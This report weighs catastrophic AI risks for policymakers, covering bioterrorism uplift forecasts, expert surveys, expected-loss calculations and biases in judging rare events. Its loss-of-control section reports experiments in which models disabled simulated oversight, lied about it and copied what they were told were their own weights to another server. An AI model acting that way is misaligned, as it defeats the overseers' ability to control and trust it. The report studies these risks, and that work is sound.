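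Most respondents did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but the researchers found that o3 had done so by April 2025. After o3 had passed the test, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 experts and forecasters about Active Site's trial (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The respondents' median estimate of the annual risk for 2028 was again 0.3%, not 1.5%, even though this survey also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The trial gave people a reason to doubt that an AI model that passes a difficult test would be just as useful in a laboratory, which they may assume when they imagine a model passing one.

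The respondents' median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual figure. Virologists were the furthest off, at 40%. Experts underestimated how soon AI would pass a written test but overestimated how much it would help in a laboratory, so there is no simple way to correct their forecasts. When 65 of the respondents answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%.

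Respondents' answers varied widely around the median. In the first round of this survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, so some respondents thought an epidemic 200 times as likely as others did. The range narrowed after they saw the trial results and one another's forecasts. By their own estimates, the median would rise to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it.

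These estimates are for human-caused outbreaks, which Parry and colleagues define to include laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks. Either could happen without AI, so the estimates don't measure the harm that AI would cause. The effect of AI is the difference between a forecast with a given AI capability and one without it.

*Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses past cases and expert judgments to estimate how much AI could raise the risk of an epidemic caused by an attacker acting alone. Its model assumes that AI helps with planning and adds 10 percentage points to the share of science graduates who could make a virus as complex as influenza. The annual probability of an epidemic then rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, which adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the 0.85-percentage-point increase gives an average of about 1.4 million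 deaths per epidemic. The result depends on AI providing that much practical help, and a trial of mid-2025 models found no sign of it.

### Loss of control over AI systems

In a loss of control scenario, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and people can regain control only by making extreme sacrifices or not at all. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the systems would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and enough access to do harm. The tendency could come from misalignment or from a person who deliberately directs a system to escape oversight.

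Researchers have seen parts of this behavior in laboratories. Models told to achieve a goal at all costs have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. In at least one experiment, a model was told that certain files were its own code and weights, and it copied them to a new server. Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which makes good behavior in a test less reassuring.

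These experiments show that such behavior is possible under conditions researchers chose, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use or whether a model could sustain it while people tried to stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that the systems of late 2025 lacked the abilities this would require, partly because they lost track of long tasks and recovered poorly from mistakes.

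That conclusion may not hold for long. According to the AI Security Institute, figures from the research nonprofit METR imply that the length of software tasks models can complete has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024. In the institute's 2026 tests, models completed simulated attacks that would take a person many hours. The ability to complete longer tasks would not by itself produce a loss of control, but it weakens one of the main reasons for thinking that current systems could not cause one.

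These harms have not happened before, so their rate can't be calculated from past events. Some experts think AI could plausibly cause human extinction, while others think it will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Saeri and colleagues cite an earlier forecasting tournament in which participants gave AI roughly a 3% chance of causing human extinction this century. Spread evenly over the remaining years, that is about 0.04% a year. A less extreme loss of control would be more likely than extinction, but there is no agreed estimate of how much more likely.

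### What the survey of 272 experts found

Saeri and colleagues asked experts about all these harms, using the Repository's categories. In September 2025, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, for the harm that a risk would cause over the next five years. In October, and again in November, the experts saw the group's answers and anonymous comments and could revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Experts rated severity only for subjects they knew about, and 84 claimed expertise in cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm.

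On average, the experts gave this category a 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 without new AI-specific measures, and a 12% chance with pragmatic ones. Dangerous capabilities had almost the same figures, 21.5% and 12%. The chance for AI pursuing its own goals was about 17%, falling to 9% with pragmatic measures. These figures can't be added up, because the categories overlap and one catastrophe could make another more likely.

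Comparing the five-year estimate of 21% with the annual epidemic forecasts requires converting it to an annual probability. If the annual probability p is constant, the chance of at least one event in five years is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. A 21% chance of catastrophe in five years means a 79% chance of none. The fifth root of 0.79 is about 0.954, so the annual probability is about 4.6%. The table applies the same method to the other estimates.

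| Estimate | One year | Five years |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, no new measures | 4.6% | 21% |
| The same, with pragmatic measures | 2.5% | 12% |
| Human-caused epidemic, baseline | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Human-caused epidemic, if AI matches top virologists | 1.5% | 7.3% |
| Human-caused epidemic, forecast after the laboratory trial | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The conversion assumes that each year carries the same risk and that the years are independent. If AI keeps improving faster than defenses do, the annual risk will be below the average at first and above it later. Small annual risks also accumulate. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 20 years would be about 61% at 4.6% a year and about 6% at 0.3% a year.

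The survey's annual figure is about 15 times the baseline for an epidemic, even though the survey's death threshold was more than 1 million and the epidemic threshold was only 100,000. Much of the difference probably comes from the survey's broader question, which covered cyberattacks and military weapons as well as biology. An event could also qualify through financial losses or damage to democracy, without any deaths.

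The survey also didn't require the harm to come from a single event. One expert who rated discrimination added up deaths over the whole five years. If others did the same with money, AI-enabled cybercrime that cost $20 billion a year would count as catastrophic after five years. The researchers had raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after finding that some risks, including cybercrime, already did more damage than that each year. The 21% could therefore partly reflect a continuing problem rather than a rare catastrophe.

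Saeri and colleagues report means, while the epidemic studies report medians. If four experts say 1% and a fifth says 50%, the median is 1% but the mean is 10.8%. The 95% confidence interval around the survey's mean, 15.1% to 27.5%, describes uncertainty about that mean, not the spread of individual answers. The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes.

The survey's estimates may be too high because its participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. But the survey ended before the AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, so its participants did not know how quickly cyber capabilities would improve in 2026. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as a summary of expert belief, not as measured frequencies, which leaves open how far policy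 should rely on them.

### Which of these harms are still rare

AI-assisted cyberattacks are not rare. Most are ordinary crime or espionage, and they are closer in frequency to the fraud that committees did write about than to an engineered epidemic. A committee writing in late 2026 could not reasonably omit them as unlikely, although the case for including them was weaker in 2023 and 2024, when some of the state reports appeared.

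Catastrophic cyberattacks are still rare, but it is less safe to call them rare than it is for epidemics. Within a few months of testing, AI models went from being unable to attack a weakly defended network without human help to being able to do so repeatedly. Nobody has published a probability for catastrophic cyberattacks separately from weapons, and the tests so far don't show how well important systems would withstand an attack.

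Median forecasts of the chance of a human-caused epidemic range from 0.2% to 1.5% a year, including those that assume much more capable AI, and the best experiment so far lowered them. "Unlikely" is a fair description if readers understand that it refers to the probability in one year, not over a generation.

Loss of control on a catastrophic scale has not happened, but that is little evidence of how likely it is with more capable systems. Those who call it unlikely are relying on a prediction about future AI that many experts in the field dispute.

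## How much weight a rare catastrophe should get

How much a government should do about a risk depends on how likely the harm is, how many people would die, how far precautions would lower the chance, and what else the money could buy. Depending on these factors, a 0.3% annual chance of a deadly epidemic could be small enough to accept or large enough to justify billions of dollars in precautions. Expected loss is the usual way to combine them, though critics object that the probabilities for AI are too unreliable to use in such a calculation.

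### Expected loss and preventable loss

With p for the annual probability of an event and L for the loss if it happens, the basic formula is

expected loss = p × L

*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) equates a 1 in 10,000 risk of a million deaths with 100 certain deaths, because the expected number of deaths is the same. The case for this is that governments make many decisions about risk, and a government that judges each one by expected deaths will lose fewer lives on average than one that prioritizes preventing familiar or frequent dangers.

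Most risks have more than one possible size. An attack on a power grid might black out one city for an hour or several countries for weeks, so the full calculation adds up every outcome:

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

The worst outcome doesn't always contribute most to total expected harm. *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), a review of Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe* (2004), suggests that moderate catastrophes may matter more than extreme ones for bioterrorism and climate change.

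As in the earlier choice between fraud and an infrastructure attack, spending should depend on the loss that a policy would prevent. If a policy lowers the annual probability by Δp and costs C a year, then

net benefit = Δp × L − C

A government with a fixed budget would do best to rank its options by the expected loss each prevents per dollar, (Δp × L) ÷ C, where Δp is the reduction in the probability of the harm, L is the loss if the harm occurs, and C is the option's cost in dollars.

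### A rule that costs $1 billion a year

Suppose an epidemic would kill 100,000 people. The experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues put the baseline risk of one at 0.3% a year, which works out to 300 expected deaths a year. They estimated that the risk would rise to 1.5% a year, or 1,500 expected deaths, if AI matched top virologists.

US agencies compare deaths with dollars using the value of a statistical life, which reflects what people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower that risk by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently uses that value, which the department updates for inflation and income.

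At that value, 100,000 deaths are a loss of $1.42 trillion. A rule that costs $1 billion a year breaks even when Δp × L = C, so

Δp = $1 billion ÷ $1.42 trillion ≈ 0.0007

The rule must therefore lower the annual probability by about 0.07 percentage points, or 1 in 1,420. That is a cut of almost a quarter if the probability starts at 0.3%, but only about 5% if it starts at 1.5%. Either way, the rule would prevent about 70 expected deaths a year.

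These numbers are illustrative, and the table shows how the answer moves when one input changes.

| Change to the example | Required cut, in percentage points | As a share of 0.3% | As a share of 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 23% | 5% |
| Rule costs $100 million a year | 0.007 | 2% | 0.5% |
| Rule costs $5 billion a year | 0.35 | Can't break even | 23% |
| Event kills 10,000 people | 0.70 | Can't break even | 47% |
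| Event kills 1 million people | 0.007 | 2% | 0.5% |
| Value of a life is $9.1 million, as in 2012 | 0.11 | 37% | 7% |
| Event also does $1 trillion in economic damage | 0.04 | 14% | 3% |

The value of a life matters less than the other inputs, because plausible values vary much less than plausible death tolls. The example probably understates the deaths, since the experts gave their probabilities for any epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. But many of the deaths would occur abroad. If a government counted only its own citizens and they made up a quarter of the dead, the rule would have to remove 94% of a 0.3% risk.

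The rule's effect is the hardest number to find. In the same survey, stronger AI safeguards and DNA screening together cut the median forecast by 0.85 percentage points. A cut that large would be worth about $12 billion a year in this example, 12 times what a $1 billion rule needs. But the forecast assumed far more practical help from AI than Active Site's trial found.

### Heavy tails, irreversibility and risk aversion

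Losses from some kinds of disaster are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous events account for much of the total harm. Parson reports that the expected death toll from asteroids is 1,000 to 10,000 people a year, almost all from the largest and rarest impacts, although no impact in recorded history has killed anywhere near that many people.

A common model of heavy tails is the power law, in which the chance that an event exceeds size x is

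P(L > x) = (m ÷ x)^α

where m is the smallest event that counts and α sets how quickly large events become rare. The average loss is αm ÷ (α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. Suppose that m is 100 deaths and α is 1.2. Only about 1 event in 4,000 would then kill more than 100,000 people, but those events would account for a quarter of all expected deaths. A record of 100 past events would have a 97.5% chance of containing none of them, so anyone who averaged the record would probably underestimate the risk. Nobody knows whether harms from AI follow such a curve, or what α would be.

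Irreversible harm gives governments a reason to act before they know how large a risk is. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares early precautions to buying a financial option, because a regulator pays something now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. A developer that publishes a model's weights, for instance, can't take them back. Suppose that delaying publication for a year of testing costs $200 million in lost benefits, and that the tests have a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing a danger that would otherwise cause $500 billion in damage. The delay prevents an expected $500 million in damage, which is more than it costs. If the developer instead kept the model on its own servers and could prevent 80% of the damage by withdrawing it, the delay would prevent only an expected $100 million in damage, which is less than it costs.

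Risk aversion can also raise the weight of a catastrophe above its expected loss, and it matters much more for events that could ruin a whole society than for smaller ones. Economists usually assume that a dollar matters more to people when they have less money. One standard formula measures well-being as −1 ÷ w, where w is income. On that assumption, a society would give up 0.89% of its income to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 90% of it, about ten times the expected loss of 0.09%. To remove the same chance of losing 5%, it would pay only about 5% more than the expected loss. The $1.42 trillion in the epidemic example is close to 5% of annual US output, so risk aversion would barely change that result.

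According to a summary by the American Economic Association, the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck argue in *Averting Catastrophes* that governments should consider all the major threats together, because each one is a background risk that affects which other risks are worth taking. It might be reasonable for a society to pay 5% of its income to prevent any one of ten disasters, but preventing all ten at that price would take half its income, which would be reckless.

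### Three arguments for precaution

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. In terms of the formula, a response is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of the failure by more than C ÷ L. This threshold falls as L rises or C falls. A state committee can add a paragraph about AI-enabled weapons at almost no cost, so the threshold for mentioning them is far lower than for a $1 billion rule.

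Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Engineers at the company that supplied the booster seals warned against launching in the cold, and managers overruled them. Price concludes that institutions should be slow to dismiss expert warnings when a mistake would be disastrous. He compares this to criminal courts, which put the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so harmful. He would put a similar burden on people who dismiss catastrophic AI risk, including experts in the field.

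The comparison has limits. Engineers who had worked on the seals could identify a specific defect, while AI researchers disagree about whether there is a comparable one in AI. Delaying the launch would also have cost little compared with losing the shuttle, but some proposed AI precautions would cost far more than a delayed launch. Price's principle is a persuasive reason to investigate a risk, but it doesn't determine how much to spend on it.

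Posner tried to answer the question of spending with what Parson calls an inverse cost-benefit method. It divides what a government now spends on a risk by the loss from a catastrophe, which gives the probability at which that spending would make sense. For bioterrorism, Posner assumed 100 million American deaths at $7 million each and added other harms to reach $1 quadrillion. The United States was spending about $2 billion a year, so

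implied probability = $2 billion ÷ $1 quadrillion = 2 in a million per year

Posner thought the real probability was much higher and concluded that the country was spending too little. Parson agreed and guessed that the probability was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 a year. But the method assumes that spending reduces risk proportionally, and it doesn't show what to buy. Many defenses against bioterrorism involve police powers and limits on research, and their main drawback is the harm to civil liberties rather than the expense.

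Small changes to the inputs can also reverse the answer. Posner considered whether a particle collider was worth running, given a remote chance that it would destroy the Earth. At a probability of 1 in 10 million a year, the risk cost about $500 million over the collider's lifetime, turning a $400 million net benefit into a $100 million loss. Parson shows that using a different team of physicists' upper limit of 1 in 500 million reduces the cost of the risk to $10 million and makes the collider worthwhile.

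Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gives three reasons to take extra care against worst cases. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may delay a precaution without good reason when its costs are immediate and its benefits come much later. Regulators sometimes face uncertainty, meaning they can't assign probabilities at all. Only the third is a reason to weight a catastrophe by something other than its expected loss. The first two are reasons to expect that governments will give catastrophes less weight than expected loss warrants, although Sunstein has also warned that vivid fears can make people ignore probability altogether.

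### What aviation and nuclear regulators tolerate

Another approach is to ask how much risk society accepts from other dangerous technologies. Price estimates that there are about 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity, but doesn't say what period the limit should cover. The tournament forecast that Saeri and colleagues cite implies an annual extinction risk of roughly 0.04%, which is about 4,000 times the limit if the limit applies to one year.

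Formal safety standards differ in what they measure. US certification guidance for large aircraft calls for limiting the probability of catastrophic failures to about 1 in a billion per flight hour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep a neighbor's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident to no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. It also uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year for serious damage to a reactor's core, which would permit one such accident a century in a fleet of 100 reactors. A damaged core need not kill anyone if the containment building holds, so this benchmark is less lax than it looks next to the aviation one.

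Governments respond inconsistently to small risks. Johnson notes that the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration often act on a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. Yet a government laboratory started up a particle collider in 2000 after one risk model put the chance of destroying the Earth at no more than 1 in 10,000. The physicists later lowered that limit to 1 in 100,000, and most experts considered the disaster nearly impossible. Johnson argues more broadly that agencies tend to be more lenient about risks they create themselves.

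The public seems to want AI to meet a strict standard. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians in which 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce a catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%. Respondents didn't have to give up anything to answer this way, so their answers probably overstate how much people would give up for safety.

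Standards based on individual risk are poorly suited to rare catastrophes. If 300 expected deaths a year are spread across about 8 billion people, each person's annual risk is about 1 in 27 million, roughly the risk of dying on one commercial flight. By that measure, the epidemic in the example would be tolerable. But its victims would all die in the same disaster, which might also shut down hospitals and businesses that others depend on. A regulator that cares about this needs a separate limit on the probability of mass deaths.

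### Whether the probabilities are good enough

All of these calculations need a probability. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't rely on any existing estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Car insurers can count past accidents, but nothing resembling extinction by AI has ever happened. Astronomers can use physics and data on thousands of small impacts to estimate how often large asteroids strike, but there is no theory for making a similar estimate about loss of control over AI.

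Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe rest on personal judgment and vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The experts' median was 3%, compared with 0.38% for people with strong records in forecasting, and few participants changed their minds after months of discussion.

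A forecaster's good record on other questions can't show whether to trust their estimate of a rare catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives an answer below 1%. This forecaster would rate a one-in-a-million event 10,000 times too likely, but such events are so rare that the error would hardly affect the forecaster's score. Detecting the difference would take on the order of 100 million forecasts with one common scoring method and a trillion with another. In general, if the lowest answer allowed is ε, the two methods need on the order of 1 ÷ ε⁴ and 1 ÷ ε⁶ forecasts.

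Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Under one popular scoring method, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, which encourages high guesses. They acknowledge reasons for underestimates too, but set these aside because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom.

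The law professor Matthew Tokson disagrees. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, points out that governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. Tokson also argues that forecasters can break extinction into steps and estimate each from experience:

P(extinction) = P(superhuman AI) × P(misaligned, if superhuman) × P(extinction, if misaligned)

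For the first step, forecasters could look at fields where AI already outperforms people. For misalignment, they could look at cases such as an AI system that was supposed to sort data quickly and deleted it instead. For extinction, they could look at how humans and invasive species have wiped out other animals.

These examples help show that each step is possible, but they don't establish how likely it is. If each of the three estimates could be wrong by a factor of 3, their product could be wrong by a factor of 27. Tokson's stronger argument is that uncertainty is no excuse for doing nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor also favor acting, through policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help on balance even if the risk were negligible.

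Requiring a policy to be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible is too strict, because almost any insurance would fail that test. A homeowner wastes the premium on fire insurance if the risk of fire is negligible, but most homeowners still buy it. A fairer test is whether a policy does well across the range of plausible probabilities, including the high ones.

Tokson's alternative is maximin, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin needs no probabilities, but under its strict form, a policy that halves the chance of a catastrophe is no better than having no policy, because the worst outcome is the same. To justify the policy, Tokson has to argue that it makes the catastrophe less likely, which again depends on probability.

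Price puts the burden of proof on the other side, and so do Narayanan and Kapoor. Each position is right for some policies. Reporting dangerous test results takes developers little effort, so weak evidence can justify requiring it. Stopping AI development would do great harm if the danger turned out to be imaginary, so it requires much stronger evidence.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

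If a loss is large enough, even an absurdly small probability can produce a large expected loss. *Invading the Moon* (Healy, 2004) quotes a satirist who puts the expected cost of an attack by moon men at 1,500 and the cost of blowing up the moon at 1,000, and concludes that we should blow up the moon. Healy remarks that Posner uses much the same method seriously. Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money by threatening an implausible but colossal harm.

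Extinction estimates are especially prone to this problem. Multiplying 8 billion deaths by $14.2 million gives about $114 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-billion annual chance of extinction would justify spending $114 million a year. The $114 quadrillion is about a thousand times the world's annual output, and it is meaningless as a price because the value of a statistical life comes from what people pay for small reductions in risk. Some people also count everyone who might ever be born, which makes the loss so large that no other problem could compare.

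A one-in-a-billion chance of an event that kills 100,000 people would justify spending only $1,420 a year, so wildly improbable epidemics of that size can't take over the budget. Price responds to the worry that tiny chances of larger catastrophes could do so by arguing that experts' estimates of AI risk are far from tiny. This response works only if those estimates are meaningful, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny.

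### Which objections apply to cyberattacks and weapons

Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about the lack of similar events is much weaker for cyberattacks. Companies and governments have records of many past attacks, and testers can measure how often AI models break into simulated networks. Weapons fall in between. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that past deaths from terrorism give a usable trend, but deaths from AI are too few to give one and would reveal little about future systems anyway. Even with good records, researchers have to extrapolate from ordinary attacks to far larger ones. This takes less extrapolation than predicting extinction, but the estimates can still be badly wrong.

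The problem of checking forecasters' records also applies to engineered epidemics, because no realistic number of forecasts would show whether someone who says 0.3% judges such risks better than someone who says 0.03%. The disagreement is large enough to change policy. The middle half of first-round answers to Parry and colleagues ran from 0.005% to 1%. In the break-even example, removing the risk entirely would be worth $71 million a year at the low end of that range and $14.2 billion at the high end. A $1 billion rule could never pay for itself at the low end, but at the high end it would only have to remove 7% of the risk.

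*Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* found that expert reviewers also differed substantially over the dangers of the same projects and how to manage them. Some reviewers are therefore probably allowing more risk, or less, than the public would accept.

Evidence can at least change forecasts about weapons and cyberattacks, as the laboratory trial of novices did. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasts of AI's performance on realistic tasks, because people can soon check them. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply from a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that track records hold forecasters accountable. They do so for predictions about AI progress, but not for predictions about whether a capable model would lead to mass deaths.

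The strength of the objection about restricting freedom depends more on the policy than on the harm it is meant to prevent. Mandatory screening of DNA orders is a modest burden whether it prevents an epidemic or human extinction. Banning the publication of model weights restricts people much more, even if the aim is to stop ordinary cyberattacks.

### Pairing written scenarios with insurers' estimates

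Governments could try to improve the estimates instead of using bad ones or none. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes and that insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The idea comes from the US terrorism insurance program, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One scenario for a car bomb in Atlanta specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive, the radioactive material and the wind direction.

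The process has six steps, which repeat:

1. An agency, company or nonprofit writes a scenario.
2. Underwriters estimate its probability and the losses it would cause.
3. Meanwhile, they revise their estimates for real events as these occur.
4. The agency combines the results into an updated estimate of the risk.
5. It publishes the scenario and the estimate.
6. It writes a new scenario and begins again.

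For each type of event, the expected annual loss is its frequency, λ, times its average severity, ξ. Carpenter and colleagues use this to work out how much an analyst who doesn't write scenarios will miss. If the analyst would notice only a fraction π of the imagined risk, the error is

(π − 1) × λ × ξ

A scenario that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $100 billion has an expected loss of $100 million a year. An analyst with a 20% chance of thinking of it would underestimate that expected loss by $80 million a year on average.

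Carpenter and colleagues want to keep the writers and underwriters separate. A writer's job is to make a disaster vivid and coherent, which can also make it seem more likely than it is. Underwriters who had no part in writing the story are freer to call it nearly impossible. The method could therefore lower estimates inflated by fear as well as raise those that leave out unfamiliar dangers. A detailed scenario also shows where someone could intervene. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to design a nerve agent, makes it in a borrowed laboratory and spreads it on the New York subway. The authorities could look for suspicious AI queries, monitor laboratories or warn passengers.

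The terrorism program is only a partial precedent, because insurers mainly use its scenarios to estimate losses, not probabilities. Insurers know a lot about the cost of closing a city center, but they have no special knowledge of how often someone will use AI to make a nerve agent. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore still applies to λ, even if underwriters estimate ξ well. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that no real event would correct errors in the estimates, that writers may favor familiar or dramatic disasters, and that attackers could learn from published scenarios. Their basic model also treats catastrophes as independent, although one successful attack could easily inspire others.

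Insurance could also make the people who create a risk pay for it. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) suggests this for dangerous biological research, after an official review of influenza experiments quantified the risks but not the benefits. A funder would commission a risk assessment or require liability insurance, add the resulting price to the project's cost, and decide whether the research was worth the total. Nobody would have to put a dollar value on the benefits. But as Johnson points out, compensation can't make anyone bear the cost of killing millions of people. An insurer that would go bankrupt in such a disaster has little reason to charge for losses it could never pay, so the premium would be lowest, relative to the harm, for the worst catastrophes.

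## How people judge events they have rarely seen

People seldom calculate an expected loss before deciding whether a danger deserves attention. They rely on what they have seen, read about or can easily imagine, so they can greatly underestimate or overestimate the risk of rare events. Most experiments on these errors involved students or small sums of money, so they are weaker evidence about officials than about people in general.

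### Judging by what comes to mind

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, proposed that people often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. To estimate the local divorce rate, for example, a person might think of divorced acquaintances. The shortcut usually works, because common events are easier to recall than uncommon ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy or hard to recall.

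In one test, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people judged most of the letters more common in first place. Words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K in the middle. In another version of the test, rewards for accuracy made no difference.

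When people can't recall any examples of an event, they may try to imagine how it could happen. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that an event seems nearly impossible if no plausible story comes to mind, and probable if one story is especially compelling. They also suspected that people imagine simple stories in which little changes and expect less initiative from opponents than from themselves. They offered these ideas as speculation, because nobody can check a probability judgment about a unique event against a correct answer.

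Suppose a state official wonders whether AI could help someone cause mass deaths. The official can't remember a case and, without technical training, can't work out the steps of an attack, and so concludes that the danger is remote. A colleague who has just read a detailed scenario about a nerve agent on a subway may consider the same attack likely, even though neither of them has learned anything about how often such attacks happen.

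Experience can also limit the size of the disasters people consider. Tversky and Kahneman quote a 1962 study of flood plains by Robert Kates, who found that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses managers worried about. Similarly, an official who has dealt with ransomware at one hospital might prepare for another attack of that size but not for one that shuts down every hospital in the state.

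### What eight quiet years can show

Suppose that a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year and that an official serves for eight years. If the years are independent, the chance that the official never sees the disaster is

0.99⁸ ≈ 0.92

Suppose officials each serve for eight years in a job where a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year. About 92% of them would never see one. Most of the others would see one disaster in eight years, a rate of 12.5%. The average rate across all the officials would be correct, but no official would see the true rate of 1% in their own career. Most would see a rate that was too low, and a few would see one that was far too high.

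The table shows the chance of never seeing an event over eight years and over 30 years. It includes the baseline forecast for a human-caused epidemic (0.3% a year) and the annual equivalent of the expert survey's estimate for catastrophes from cyberattacks and weapons (4.6%).

| Annual chance | Unseen for 8 years | Unseen for 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 98% | 91% |
| 1% | 92% | 74% |
| 4.6% | 69% | 24% |
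| 10% | 43% | 4% |

Adding people to a committee doesn't help much if they all served in the same state during the same years, because they all remember the same history. Records from other places are more useful. If 50 states each had an independent 1% annual chance of a disaster, there would be a 98% chance of at least one disaster within eight years. Using other states' records this way works only for local disasters, because a worldwide epidemic would give all 50 states the same experience at once.

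Officials can reasonably learn something from years without an attack, but they learn much less when the danger is rare. Suppose an official thinks the annual chance of an attack is equally likely to be 1% or 10%. After eight years without one, the official should put the probability of the higher figure at about 32%, down from 50%. If the two possibilities are instead 0.1% and 1%, the probability of the higher figure should fall only to 48%. For AI, the quiet years are even weaker evidence, because most of them passed before today's models existed.

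People may learn from experience with a rare hazard more sensibly than psychologists often assume. *Dynamics in risk taking with a low-probability hazard* (Royal, 2017) describes an experiment in which people who faced the same uncertain risk over several periods bought insurance less often as time went on. They gave each outcome they had seen its proper weight and did not favor recent ones.

Showing people the risk over a longer period might correct some of the neglect. A 1% annual chance is a 26% chance over 30 years, which is harder to dismiss. Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther (2020), in *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events*, write that presenting risk this way could lead more people to buy flood insurance, but that it is unclear whether the effect lasts.

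### Reading the odds and learning from experience

People respond differently to a rare event depending on whether they read its probability or learn about it from experience. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested this with 100 students at the Technion in Israel. Half read the odds of each gamble. The others saw two unlabeled buttons and could press them as often as they liked to see sample results before choosing one to play for real money.

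In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32 points. The gamble was slightly worse on average, with an expected loss of 3.2 points. Among students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned from samples.

The main reason is that the students took few samples. Across the six problems in the study, they typically pressed each button about seven times, and seven tries miss a 10% event almost half the time. In the problem above, 12 students saw the large loss less often than its true odds implied, and all 12 took the gamble. Six of the 13 who saw it at least as often as the odds implied took the gamble. Hertwig and colleagues also found that later samples predicted choices better than earlier ones, which suggests that students gave recent results more weight. That conflicts with Royal's result, so it is uncertain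 how much recency matters.

Fox and Hadar (2006) reanalyzed the data in *“Decisions from experience” = sampling error + prospect theory* and concluded that almost all of the difference came from what the students happened to see. When they repeated the experiment with 46 students at Ben-Gurion University, the students estimated the frequencies they had seen very accurately. They reasoned well from samples that were too small. If 100 people each sample a 2.5% event eight times, about 82 of them will never see it. Similarly, an official with eight years of experience has probably never seen an event that has a 2.5% chance of happening each year.

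*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people and found a smaller average effect than earlier research had. Choices based on stated odds differed from choices based on samples by 9.7 percentage points on average. The difference was about 20 points when one option was certain and the other risky, and it nearly disappeared when both were risky. Small samples were the largest cause, but some difference remained even when the samples closely matched the true odds.

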